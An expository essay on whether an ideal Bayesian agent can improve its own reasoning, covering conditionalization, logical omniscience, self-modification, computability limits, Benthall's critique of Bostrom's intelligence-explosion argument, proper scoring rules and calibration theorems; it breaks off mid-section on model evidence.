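# Whether an ideal Bayesian agent can improve its own reasoning

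## What an ideal Bayesian agent is and what improving it could mean

Bayesian decision theory describes an agent that holds beliefs in degrees, revises them by a fixed rule when it gets new evidence, and picks the act that its beliefs and preferences together rank highest. The theory is named after Thomas Bayes, whose 1763 essay contained its core ideas about belief. Philosophers treat it as a standard of rationality, and statisticians write software that follows it. An agent that met the standard perfectly would make no errors of reasoning, so it is not obvious what it could fix. But people do get better at thinking, and a machine can in principle rewrite its own program. Epistemology, decision theory and the theory of computation all bear on whether an ideal agent could want to do the same, and whether it could tell a good rewrite from a bad one.

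### Belief, evidence and choice

A degree of belief, or credence, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident an agent is that something is true. The prior is the set of credences the agent has before the evidence in question arrives. Take a walker who gives rain today a prior probability of 0.3. She owns a barometer, and she thinks its needle falls on 70% of mornings before rain and on 20% of mornings before a dry day. This morning the needle has fallen. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H on the supposition that some evidence E is true:

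P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

The probability that the needle falls and rain follows is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the probability that it falls and the day is dry is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. P(E), the total probability that the needle falls, is therefore 0.35. The probability of rain given the falling needle is 0.21 / 0.35, or 0.6.

So far this is undisputed arithmetic. Conditionalization is the further rule that if the walker learns E and nothing else, her new probability of rain should be 0.6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the rule as reducing the credence in every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, then scaling up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. The ratios among the surviving possibilities stay the same because the evidence does not discriminate among them. On the usual reading, credences may change only in this way, so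 an agent that has learned nothing may not change its credences.

None of this determines which prior the agent starts with. Subjective Bayesians allow any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians add further requirements, such as spreading credence evenly when there is no reason to do otherwise. Coherence alone is a weak constraint, so an agent can be ideal in the Bayesian sense and still start with a terrible picture of the world. On some coherent priors, for example, seeing a hundred black ravens makes it less likely that the next one is black.

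Choosing an act requires utilities as well as beliefs. Utilities are numbers that measure how strongly the agent prefers each outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, being dry but burdened with an umbrella has a utility of 5, being wet has 0, and being dry with free hands has 10. At a 0.6 chance of rain, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. Before she looked at the barometer, leaving it would have had an expected utility of 7. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If they were 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10, the outcomes would be ranked the same way, but leaving the umbrella would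 have the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

### What "ideal" assumes

The word "ideal" covers four assumptions. The first is coherence: the agent's credences obey the laws of probability. An agent that put 0.75 on a claim and 0.30 on its denial would be willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. Exactly one bet pays out, so the agent spends $105 to get back $100 whatever happens. The second assumption is that the agent updates by conditionalization, without mistakes.

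The assumption of logical omniscience causes most of the trouble. It says that the agent is certain of every logical and mathematical truth without taking any time to work it out. Certainty of logical truths follows from coherence, because a logical truth holds in every possibility and the credences in all the possibilities sum to 1, so the logical truth gets a credence of 1. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity entails an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had recorded at least fifty years before. He rightly became more confident in the theory, although he had made no new observation. An ideal agent could never be in his position, because it would have seen the entailment as soon as it considered the theory. The remaining assumption, unlimited computation, lets the agent know all these truths immediately and evaluate every act in every possibility before choosing one.

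A physical agent can meet part of this ideal on a small scale. A spreadsheet, for example, can hold coherent credences over ten possibilities and update them without error. But no program can be certain of every mathematical truth. Those truths include whether each possible program ever stops, and no program can work that out for all of them. Size is a separate obstacle. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside it. He can hold every possible game in his mind and never needs to think about his own brain. Emmy lives inside the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store an exact model of it, and an exact model of herself would have to be as big as she is. Unlike Alexei, she can improve herself, because she is made of parts she can access.

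This is a problem for a theory of self-improvement, because Bayesian theory fits Alexei, who cannot alter himself, but fits Emmy only roughly. Defenders of the idealization usually compare it to the frictionless plane in physics, where one learns from the simple model, then gradually adds friction back to see what changes.

### Three senses of improvement

A change is an improvement by an agent's own standards when it has higher expected utility than making no change, given the agent's present probabilities and utilities. It is an improvement in fact when it leads to better results in the actual world, whether or not the agent could have expected them. Some changes only let the agent do the same reasoning and reach the same conclusions in less time or with less memory.

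An example from Demski's essay *Reflective Bayesianism* shows how these differ. A Bayesian agent watches a coin being flipped and considers two hypotheses: that it lands heads one time in three, and that it lands heads two times in three. The coin is actually fair, and the agent starts with even odds. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the heads-leaning hypothesis and each tail halves them, so the odds depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. With a fair coin, that difference keeps rising and falling, so the agent alternates for ever between favouring one false hypothesis and favouring the other.

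Suppose the agent's utility is the money it ends up with, and before each flip a dealer sells two tickets for 60 cents each. One pays a dollar on heads and the other pays a dollar on tails. Once heads are three ahead, the agent puts the chance of heads at about 63% and buys the heads ticket. The ticket is really worth 50 cents, so the agent loses 10 cents on average. Freezing its beliefs at the starting odds would be an improvement in fact, because the agent would then put heads at 50% on every flip, buy nothing and lose nothing.

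The agent would consider this a blunder. It is certain that the coin leans one way or the other, so it expects to learn which way soon by updating, and then to make an average profit of nearly 7 cents on each ticket. An agent with the same beliefs but stuck at the starting odds would therefore choose to install the updating rule as an improvement, and would then begin to lose money.

Demski goes further and concludes that a Bayesian could itself prefer to stop updating and stay at even odds. That seems right only if the agent has doubts that its stated probabilities leave out. The agent as described assigns zero probability to the coin being fair, so it cannot calculate that freezing its odds would be better. If it assigned some probability to a fair coin, it would learn the truth by ordinary updating and have no reason to freeze its odds.

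An agent might also reach the same conclusions with less computation. For example, it could store only the current lead of heads over tails instead of storing every flip and working through the whole record each time. Its forecasts and purchases would be the same either way. An agent with little memory should prefer the single number, while an agent with unlimited computation gains nothing from the change. In other cases, extra computation would change the agent's conclusions. Demski points out that an agent that does not know the prime factors of some large number can reasonably prefer the probabilities it would get by running an accurate factoring program, even though it cannot yet tell what they will be. This is an improvement by the agent's own standards, and only an agent that lacks logical omniscience can make it.

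### What an agent can change in itself

Self-modification is an act by which an agent changes its future policy, beliefs, utility function or program. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for every history of observations and actions. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this by giving each action two parts, one that affects the world and one that chooses the policy that will select the next action. An agent that always chooses its current policy again does not modify itself. An agent can also modify itself by accident. For example, a Mars rover changes its future policy if it drives into a rock and damages its computer.

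Learning does not count as self-modification under this definition. The walker who takes her umbrella because the needle fell is following the policy she had all along, which already included what to do if the needle fell. Similarly, a learning algorithm's behaviour changes with experience, but it follows a single rule from histories to actions throughout.

The coin-watcher could change five things:

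- its update rule, by freezing its beliefs
- its prior, by adding a fair coin to its hypotheses
- its policy, by resolving never to buy a ticket whatever it comes to believe
- its utility function, by ceasing to care about money
- its program, by storing the lead in place of the full record

These changes overlap, since a new prior or utility function will usually change the policy too. A new program need not change the policy, and Everitt and colleagues note that some rewrites may save computing time while behaviour stays essentially the same. If an agent is already running, replacing its prior means adopting new credences without new evidence, which conditionalization forbids.

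### Programs, proofs and their limits

An agent that runs on a computer is a program, and a program is text. In 1936, Alan Turing showed how to write the rules of any computing machine as a string of letters, and then as a single number. A machine can therefore take its own rules, or another machine's, as input. Turing also described a universal machine that can imitate any other machine when given that machine's rules in this form.

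A function is computable if some program, given any input, eventually stops with the right answer, however much time and memory it needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, some computable functions may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

Other functions cannot be computed by any program, however long it runs. One example is the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Suppose some program, the decider, could do this. One could then build a second program that takes a program's text and uses the decider to check whether that program stops when run on its own text. The second program loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. Run on its own text, it would stop if and only if it did not stop. This is a contradiction, so the decider cannot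 exist. The proof rules out a single method that works for every program, but people can often show that a particular program stops.

A formal proof system consists of axioms and rules of inference so explicit that a machine can check whether a sequence of formulas is a proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and complete if it always proves one or the other.

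Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that any consistent formal system able to carry out a certain amount of arithmetic has statements in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove. His second theorem is that no such system can prove its own consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that any statement one system cannot prove is provable in some other system, if only in one that adopts the statement as an axiom, so the first theorem does not mean, as people often think, that some truths cannot be proved at all. But an agent that trusts only what it can prove is still bound by the limits of its own system.

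### The question and the nine cases

Could an agent that reasons perfectly find a change to itself that it would judge an improvement? What would it need to know about itself to find one, and what do logic and computation rule out?

Nine cases bear on whether an ideal Bayesian agent can improve its own reasoning. The first is a Bayesian predictor, which Benthall (2017) argues in *Don't Fear the Reaper* gains little by rewriting itself. The second is a forecaster who judges her own forecasts with a scoring rule, a measure of accuracy. The third is whether an agent should take free evidence before it acts, and whether the answer changes if it will be unsure what it has learned. The fourth is an agent free to rewrite its own policy or goals. The fifth is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which has no model of itself. The sixth is a program that reads its own code and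 judges its own upgrades. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), which treats self-modification as a change of program, belongs to this case. The seventh is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only when it has a proof that the rewrite will be beneficial. The eighth is an agent that must prove its successors trustworthy, and its main obstacle is Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's second theorem. The ninth is a reasoner that is not logically omniscient and so is uncertain about logic and mathematics themselves.

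## Benthall's argument that a Bayesian predictor gains little by rewriting itself

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine able to improve itself might get better at doing so with each change, and could far surpass human intelligence within months or even days. Writers on AI call this an intelligence explosion. Benthall wrote *Don't Fear the Reaper* to rebut the idea. Benthall grants for the sake of argument that a machine with a large enough lead in intelligence could take over the world, but doubts that it could gain such a lead quickly by working on itself.

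Benthall argues that becoming more intelligent in a domain partly means predicting better in that domain. Someone who breaks into a computer network, for example, has to predict how the network will respond, and someone who manipulates people has to predict what they will do. Benthall counts self-improvement as another such domain. On this argument, an agent that can do little to improve its own predictions cannot set off an intelligence explosion. Benthall models the predictor as a Bayesian agent to find out how much it can improve them.

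### Growth and resistance

Bostrom describes the growth of intelligence with a simple equation:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence and dI/dt is the rate at which it changes. O is optimisation power, the skilled effort that goes into improving the system. R is recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. If six units of effort go in each year and each unit of intelligence takes three, intelligence rises by two units a year.

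A system that works on itself supplies some of its own optimisation power. Benthall writes this as O = αI + β, where I is the system's intelligence, αI is its own contribution, and β is the contribution of outsiders, such as researchers. If resistance stays at a constant k, intelligence grows at the rate dI/dt = (αI + β)/k. Each gain in intelligence raises this rate by a proportional amount, so growth is exponential.

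Bostrom also considers a more dramatic case, in which resistance falls as intelligence rises, with R = 1/I. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, notes that with Bostrom's numbers, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, passes a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18.

Benthall points out that resistance could rise instead. An agent will probably make the easy discoveries first and then have to search longer for each new one. If resistance rises in a straight line with intelligence, the equation becomes

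dI/dt = (α_o I + β_o) / (α_r I + β_r)

The subscript o marks the two numbers that set optimisation power, and r marks the two that set resistance. When I is very large, β_o and β_r hardly matter and the growth rate stays close to α_o/α_r, so intelligence keeps rising by about the same amount each year.

Suppose intelligence (I) starts at 1, optimisation power is I + 1, and resistance is I + 9. Growth starts at 2/10, or 0.2 units a year. It rises to 12/20, or 0.6, when intelligence reaches 11, and to 0.92 when intelligence reaches 91, but it never exceeds 1. If resistance had stayed at 10, growth would have been exponential. After ten years, intelligence would be 4.4 under constant resistance and 3.9 under rising resistance. An observer during those years would see growth speeding up in both cases and could not easily tell them apart. After fifty years the figures would be 296 and 29, and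 after a hundred they would be about 44,000 and 72.

Benthall writes that growth approaches α_o/α_r from below. That is true in this example, but it holds in general only when α_o × β_r is greater than α_r × β_o. With a big enough outside team, growth starts above α_o/α_r and slows towards it. Raising β_o from 1 to 19 in the example makes growth start at 2 units a year and fall towards 1. The growth is not exponential in either case.

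The outcome depends heavily on how resistance changes with intelligence. The table shows four possibilities for a system that starts at an intelligence of 1 and gets no outside help, with O = I.

| Resistance | Growth rate | Intelligence at time t | Intelligence at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/I | I² | 1/(1 − t) | already infinite at t = 1 |
| 1 | I | e^t | about 22,000 |
| √I | √I | (1 + t/2)² | 36 |
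| I | 1 | 1 + t | 11 |

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws attention to an intermediate case, in which growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time. A resistance of 1/(1 + ln I) produces such growth, with intelligence reaching about 5.6 at t = 1 and about 595 at t = 2.

Bostrom argues from the history of computing that resistance to improvement falls. Computing capacity has doubled about every 18 months, and Bostrom supposes that the effort behind this was roughly constant. If a fixed effort adds one unit to a system of size 1 and later adds two units in the same time to a system of size 2, the effort per unit has halved. Thorstad replies that the research effort behind each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Similarly, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for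 inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.

The chip figures are weaker evidence against Bostrom than they seem. Resistance is the effort per unit gained, whereas Thorstad's figure is the effort per doubling. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. If intelligence were proportional to that number, the effort per unit of intelligence would have fallen enormously, even though research effort rose eighteenfold.

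Thorstad's better objection is that intelligence does not keep pace with hardware. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have led to only linear gains in performance. But whether gains are linear depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points always means odds of about 10 to 1, ignoring draws. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. As Benthall notes, Bostrom gives no unit of intelligence, so we can't say whether its growth is linear or exponential until someone chooses one.

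### Four ways to predict better

The growth equation shows only that rising resistance would prevent an explosion. Benthall uses Bayes' theorem to argue that resistance does rise for prediction. A good predictor uses the theorem to get as close as possible to the truth. It could improve by applying the theorem more accurately, applying it faster, starting from a better prior or getting better data.

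Accuracy has a limit, because no agent can do better than a perfect update. Suppose the walker whose barometer needle has fallen forgets that rain was unlikely to begin with and considers only how often the needle falls before wet and dry days. She will put the chance of rain at 0.7/0.9, or about 78%. The correct answer is 60%, and once she reaches it by fixing her mistake, she cannot improve the calculation further. Benthall concludes that resistance becomes infinite at the limit.

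Real predictors may be a long way from that limit. An agent tracking 300 yes-or-no facts, any of which might depend on any of the others, faces 2^300 possible combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. It cannot store a probability for each, so it has to approximate. When Benthall posted the paper to an online forum and asked for comments, one reader replied that most of the skill is in this approximation. The reader said that reasoning well requires good estimates of how probable the data would be under each hypothesis, made with little memory and few observations. If reasoning were only the repeated use of Bayes' theorem, the reader argued, people would differ in intelligence only because of their processing speed and data.

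Benthall says that hardware limits an agent's speed, so an agent with fixed hardware can look for faster algorithms but will eventually run out of improvements. But hardware only limits how many operations the agent can do each second, and a better algorithm can greatly reduce how many it needs. Suppose each day's weather depends only on the weather the day before, and the walker wants to know the chance of rain thirty days from now. She could list all of the more than 500 million patterns of wet and dry for the 29 days in between and add up their probabilities. Or she could work out the chance of rain tomorrow, use that to get the chance for the following day, and reach the same answer in thirty short steps. The second method is millions of times faster on the same computer.

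Thorstad gives a reason to expect less than this. If an agent can speed up nine tenths of a program's work but not the remaining tenth, the program can never run more than ten times as fast. This limit applies to an agent that speeds up parts of its existing method, but not to one that finds a different method, as the walker did when she stopped listing patterns.

Benthall also assumes that every task has a top speed for the agent to approach. In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved, in his speed-up theorem, that some computable functions have no fastest program. For any program that computes such a function, another program computes it much faster on all but a finite number of inputs. The speed-up can be as large as one likes, provided it is computable. For one such function, the faster program needs at most the logarithm of the slower program's number of steps, so a billion steps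 become about thirty. The faster program can be sped up in the same way, and so on without end.

Blum's theorem is little use to an agent that wants to improve itself. No general method turns every program for such a function into a much faster one, so the agent cannot keep speeding itself up by repeating the same method. The speed-up can also fail on a finite number of inputs, which might include every input the agent will ever meet. And Blum constructed these functions for the proof, which gives no reason to think that ordinary Bayesian updating is one of them. The theorem refutes the assumption that a fastest program always exists, but it does not show that a real predictor can find endless speed-ups.

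Benthall makes the stronger claim that resistance to improving the prior is infinite from the start. A prior is better the more probability it gives to the process that produces the data. But by definition the prior contains everything the agent believes before seeing the data, so the agent has no other beliefs with which to find the prior's faults. A random change might happen to improve the prior, but the agent could not improve it intelligently. This seems right for an ideal agent, because an agent with coherent credences expects them to be more accurate than any particular alternative.

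The claim is less convincing for an agent that has not worked out everything its beliefs imply. One forum reader objected that people and programs learn good priors rather than getting them by luck, either from experience or by optimisation that needs no contact with the outside world. Benthall could answer that learning a prior from experience is just using data. An exact Bayesian who is unsure which of several priors to use can weight them and update the weights, but the weighted mixture is itself a single prior that the agent had all along. Optimisation without new data is harder to dismiss because, although an ideal agent would learn nothing from it, an agent with limited reasoning may discover that its starting assumptions have consequences it does not believe.

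Data can make up for a bad prior. If an agent starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the true hypothesis, and each observation doubles the odds in favour of that hypothesis, ten observations are enough to make the hypothesis slightly more likely than not. If the agent starts by giving the true hypothesis a probability of zero, no amount of data can raise it.

Benthall sets no upper limit on improvement from data and doesn't estimate how hard the data is to get, which depends on the agent's surroundings. Benthall argues that an agent cannot get new data by itself, because it has to interact with whatever it is trying to predict. More data also may not make its predictions more accurate. If the walker records the weather only on days when she goes out, and she mostly goes out on fine days, a longer record will make her more confident in a forecast that is too dry.

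This division between what an agent can do alone and what it needs the world for is less clear than it looks. One reader pointed out that an agent with internet access could read only a small fraction of the internet in any reasonable time. Its limit is how fast and how well it can process data that people have already collected. Some problems require no new data. The printed numbers in a sudoku determine the solution, so a solver can do better only by improving her method.

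An ideal Bayesian agent already updates perfectly, so it is at Benthall's limit for accuracy. It has unlimited computation, so a faster algorithm would not help it, and it has no grounds for replacing its prior. It can improve only by gathering more data, which is ordinary learning rather than self-modification. Benthall's conclusion therefore holds for the ideal agent, but it follows almost directly from the definition of one, and an intelligence explosion would start with an agent that is far from ideal.

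### How far away the limits are

Several of the forum readers objected to the argument as a whole, saying that Benthall shows that improvement from better algorithms must stop somewhere and then concludes that it will not get far. Few people dispute that it must stop. Bostrom's argument depends on how hard improvement is for an agent of roughly human intelligence, and a limit far above that level would not slow the agent much at first.

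A small change to the growth equation shows how much room for improvement there could be. Suppose the limit is an intelligence of 1,000, the agent starts at 1, and resistance is 1/(1 − I/1000). Resistance becomes infinite at 1,000, as Benthall says it should. But it is only 1.001 at the start and 2 at an intelligence of 500, so the agent can become 500 times as intelligent before improvement is twice as hard. If its optimisation power equals its intelligence, its growth is very nearly exponential for most of that time, and then levels off as it approaches the limit.

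One reader agreed that resistance cannot stay constant forever, but added that the same is true of mould in a fridge and of a nuclear explosion, which both grow almost exponentially at first and then flatten out at very different scales. Another comment suggests a reason to think the limits might be high. The human brain runs on about as much power as a light bulb and has to fit through the birth canal, yet evolution produced John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century. A machine would not have either constraint.

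Another reader said Benthall would need to show that resistance rises at least in proportion to intelligence over the range that matters. That condition is slightly too strict, because resistance that rises only with the square root of intelligence would already rule out sustained exponential growth, as the table shows. But Benthall does not estimate how resistance changes over any range. Benthall gives limits for the four factors but not how far an agent is from those limits, so we cannot tell whether a particular agent would gain a great deal from rewriting itself or almost nothing.

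After presenting the growth equation, Benthall admits that the argument is not decisive and describes it as a reason to take resistance seriously. Benthall makes a similar admission in the closing discussion. Even so, the subtitle is *Refuting Bostrom's Superintelligence Argument*, and in the abstract Benthall dismisses concern about an intelligence explosion as misplaced. One reader objected to the word "refuting" for this reason. Only the modest version seems defensible to me: anyone who predicts an explosion has to give some reason to think that resistance will stay low for long enough.

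Benthall also concludes that improving a system's predictions would mainly require faster hardware and better data, and that people who regulate computing equipment and data storage may therefore have more influence over the future of AI than people who design algorithms.

Recent language models provide a rough check on this, although they are not ideal Bayesians and do not improve purely by rewriting themselves. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year, though their range runs from no fall to fiftyfold. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. This counts against Benthall's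 emphasis on hardware, but some of what researchers call algorithmic progress is better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public methods and data sets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs and training methods, though they warn that data quality may matter less for large models. Hardware also helps researchers find better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many new algorithms save little computation in small training runs and much more in large ones.

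## A forecaster who judges her own forecasts

Benthall argued that an agent cannot deliberately improve its prior, because it has no other beliefs with which to find the prior's faults. But weather forecasters regularly find faults in their forecasts by scoring them against the weather. A coherent forecaster can even work out beforehand what score she expects and whether she would expect a better one from different probabilities.

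### The penalty she expects

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each combination of forecast and outcome. Meteorologists have used one called the Brier score since 1950. For a single forecast, the penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counting as 1 and a dry day as 0. A 0.7 forecast of rain receives a penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't.

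Suppose the forecaster's credence in rain is 0.7. If she reports 0.7, she expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 0.8, she expects 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.22, and reporting 0.6 also gives 0.22. For a credence of p and a report of q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The p(1 − p) term comes from her uncertainty about the weather, and she cannot reduce it by changing her report. The (q − p)² term is zero only if she reports her own credence.

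A scoring rule is strictly proper if every agent with coherent probabilities expects those probabilities to receive a lower penalty than any others. Joyce lists several such rules besides the Brier score in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009). One is the logarithmic score, whose penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

Some natural-looking rules are not strictly proper. If the penalty were the distance from the truth, without squaring, the forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 and only 0.3 from claiming to be certain of rain. Joyce gives the example of a fair die. Someone who gives a credence of 5/6 to each of the six claims "this face will not come up" expects a total penalty of about 1.67 under this rule. She would expect a total penalty of only 1 from being certain of all six claims, although they cannot all be true.

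In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis introduced the term "immodest" for a method of estimation that estimates its own accuracy to be at least as high as any rival's. He compared a family of rules, devised by Rudolf Carnap, that combine an initial assumption with the frequencies in a sample. Under Lewis's assumptions, exactly one rule in the family was immodest, and sometimes it was the rule that ignores the initial assumption. If the sample is a single coin toss that landed heads, that rule predicts heads on every later toss. Lewis thought it unreasonable to adopt such a rule and suggested reconsidering his assumptions, including the measure of accuracy. With a strictly proper measure, every coherent set of probabilities is immodest.

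In *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, Lewis held that trust in a method can be stable only if the method is immodest, since anyone who trusted a modest method should begin by following its recommendation to replace it. Joyce, adapting an argument by Allan Gibbard, gives a similar reason for using strictly proper scoring rules. If a forecaster expects other credences to be more accurate than her own, her own beliefs give her a reason not to rely on them. Joyce thinks a scoring rule is at fault if it puts obviously sensible credences in this position.

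So the result follows partly from the choice of measure, and it doesn't show that a forecaster's prior is good. A colleague who puts the probability of rain at 0.1 expects a penalty of 0.09 from her own forecast and 0.45 from a forecast of 0.7, while the forecaster who chose 0.7 likewise expects her own forecast to do better.

The result also covers only credences that the forecaster could name now. She can expect tomorrow's forecast, made after she sees a satellite photograph, to be better than today's, so the choice of an update rule is a separate question.

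### Certain of being well calibrated

A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, on 60% of the days when she forecasts 60%, and so on. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent forecaster who sees how her forecasts turn out is certain in advance that she will be well calibrated in the long run.

Each evening the forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, knowing everything that has happened so far. Someone picks a set of days on which to test her, using any rule that determines by the evening before whether a day is included. They might choose every day with a forecast close to 30%, every Tuesday, or every day that follows a wet one. Dawid's theorem is that she gives probability 1 to the claim that, if the test set keeps growing for ever, the gap between her average forecast on those days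 and the proportion of them that are wet shrinks to zero.

In the proof, her error on a given day is 1 minus the forecast if it rains and 0 minus the forecast if it doesn't. Given what she knows the evening before, she expects this error to average zero, because otherwise she would have made a different forecast. She therefore expects her errors to add up like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Choosing test days is like choosing which rounds to bet on, so it gives no advantage.

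Dawid divides the error on the nth test day by n before adding it to the total. The variance of a single error is at most 1/4, so the variance of the total is never more than

¼ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = π²/24

or about 0.41. A theorem about fair games, the martingale convergence theorem, implies that a total with limited variance settles down to some finite value with probability 1. But if her average error stayed at 0.1, the total would grow like 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which increases without limit. So she is certain that her average error will shrink to zero.

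She keeps this certainty even when her record is very bad. Suppose that each evening she names a temperature that she thinks tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to be above or below, and the maximum is above it on 80 of the first 100 days. By her own probabilities, the chance of 80 or more was less than one in a billion. If her prior treats the record as a sign of warmer weather, she may start naming higher temperatures. But whatever temperature she names next, she will still give tomorrow's maximum exactly a 50% chance of exceeding it.

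Suppose it rains on only 20% of the days when a forecaster says the chance of rain is 30%. A common suggestion is that she should say 20% whenever she is inclined to say 30%. Dawid objects that this is incoherent. She already took account of all her past forecasts and their outcomes when she arrived at 30%, so she would be giving the same event two different probabilities on the same evidence.

Dawid described the implications of the theorem as destructive. Real forecasters are rarely perfectly calibrated, and a sensible one would accept that she might not be, but under the theory she must give miscalibration a probability of zero. That conflicts with Cromwell's rule, Dennis Lindley's name for the principle that one should not give a probability of zero to anything that could happen. Dawid accepts exceptions for events we can safely ignore, such as a dart hitting one exact point on a board,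 but does not think miscalibration is one of them.

Dawid advises treating one's probabilities like the output of a medical diagnosis program, which doctors use while it seems to work and modify or discard when its predictions don't match what happens. He admits that a forecaster who follows this advice is incoherent, and that nothing guarantees she will do better than a coherent one.

In a comment published with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane accepts the theorem but sees nothing unreasonable in it. He says coherence is a very mild requirement, since even a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. The forecaster must also have already decided how she would respond to every possible record to have the kind of prior the theorem assumes, so Kadane asks why she should change her mind when she sees one of those records.

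Kadane's question is a good one to ask about an ideal agent, but it applies less well to people, who, as Kadane says, cannot write down such a prior. A person who sees 80 days out of 100 turn out the same way should suspect that she left something out.

But an ideal agent may also have left out a possibility. The agent described earlier watches a fair coin but considers only coins that land heads one time in three or two times in three, so it stays miscalibrated forever. Whenever heads lead tails by three, which happens infinitely often, the agent gives the next flip a 63% chance of heads, but heads follow only half the time. The agent starts out giving this whole pattern a probability of zero, and it still does after any number of flips.

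### A bad sequence for every forecaster

Dawid left open whether a coherent forecaster could use her own record to remain calibrated for every possible sequence of weather. Oakes showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) that no coherent forecaster can.

Oakes imagines that the chance of rain each day depends on the forecast. When the forecast is 50% or less, the chance of rain is 50 percentage points higher than the forecast. When the forecast is above 50%, the chance is 100% minus the forecast. A forecast of 30% thus leads to an 80% chance of rain, and a forecast of 70% leads to a 30% chance. The chance never equals the forecast, so if the forecaster repeats any forecast indefinitely, the proportion of those days that are wet will approach a different number.

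Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) uses a simpler version without chances, in which it rains on every day with a forecast below 50% and stays dry on every other day. At least one of these two groups contains infinitely many days, and in that group the average forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. This is a diagonal argument, like the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, because it defines the weather as the opposite of what the system predicts. It works against any method that determines each forecast from the past record, whether or not the method is Bayesian.

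Suppose a forecaster thinks that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, independently of the other days, and starts with all values of that chance equally likely. After r wet days out of n, her forecast is (r + 1)/(n + 2). Her first forecast is 1/2, so the first day is dry. Her second is 1/3, so the second day is wet. Her third is 1/2 again, so the third day is dry. Her fourth is 2/5, so the fourth day is wet, and the weather keeps alternating in this way.

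Her overall record looks excellent, because her forecasts approach 50% and half the days are wet. But it never rains on the days when she says 50%, and it always rains on the days when she says slightly less. Dawid suggests exposing this by testing her forecasts only on days that follow a wet day. She would fail this test every time and still never learn the pattern, because her prior gives no weight to the idea that one day's weather affects the next.

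None of this gives her a reason to change her prior. Any prior she adopted instead would have its own bad sequence, and she has no reason to think that the weather depends on her forecasts.

### Choosing a model by its evidence

A forecaster who had given even a little credence to alternating weather would have learned the pattern quickly. Statisticians measure this kind of learning with model evidence, or marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data under a model before anyone has seen them. If the model has unknown quantities, such as a coin's bias, its evidence is the average probability of the data over their possible values, weighted by the prior.

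Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten tosses, in a particular order. If a model assumes the coin is fair, it gives this sequence, like any other sequence of ten, a probability of 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1024. In a second model, the chance of heads, θ, is unknown, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This model's evidence, the probability it gives the sequence, is the average of θ⁹(1 − θ) over all values of θ, which is 1/110.

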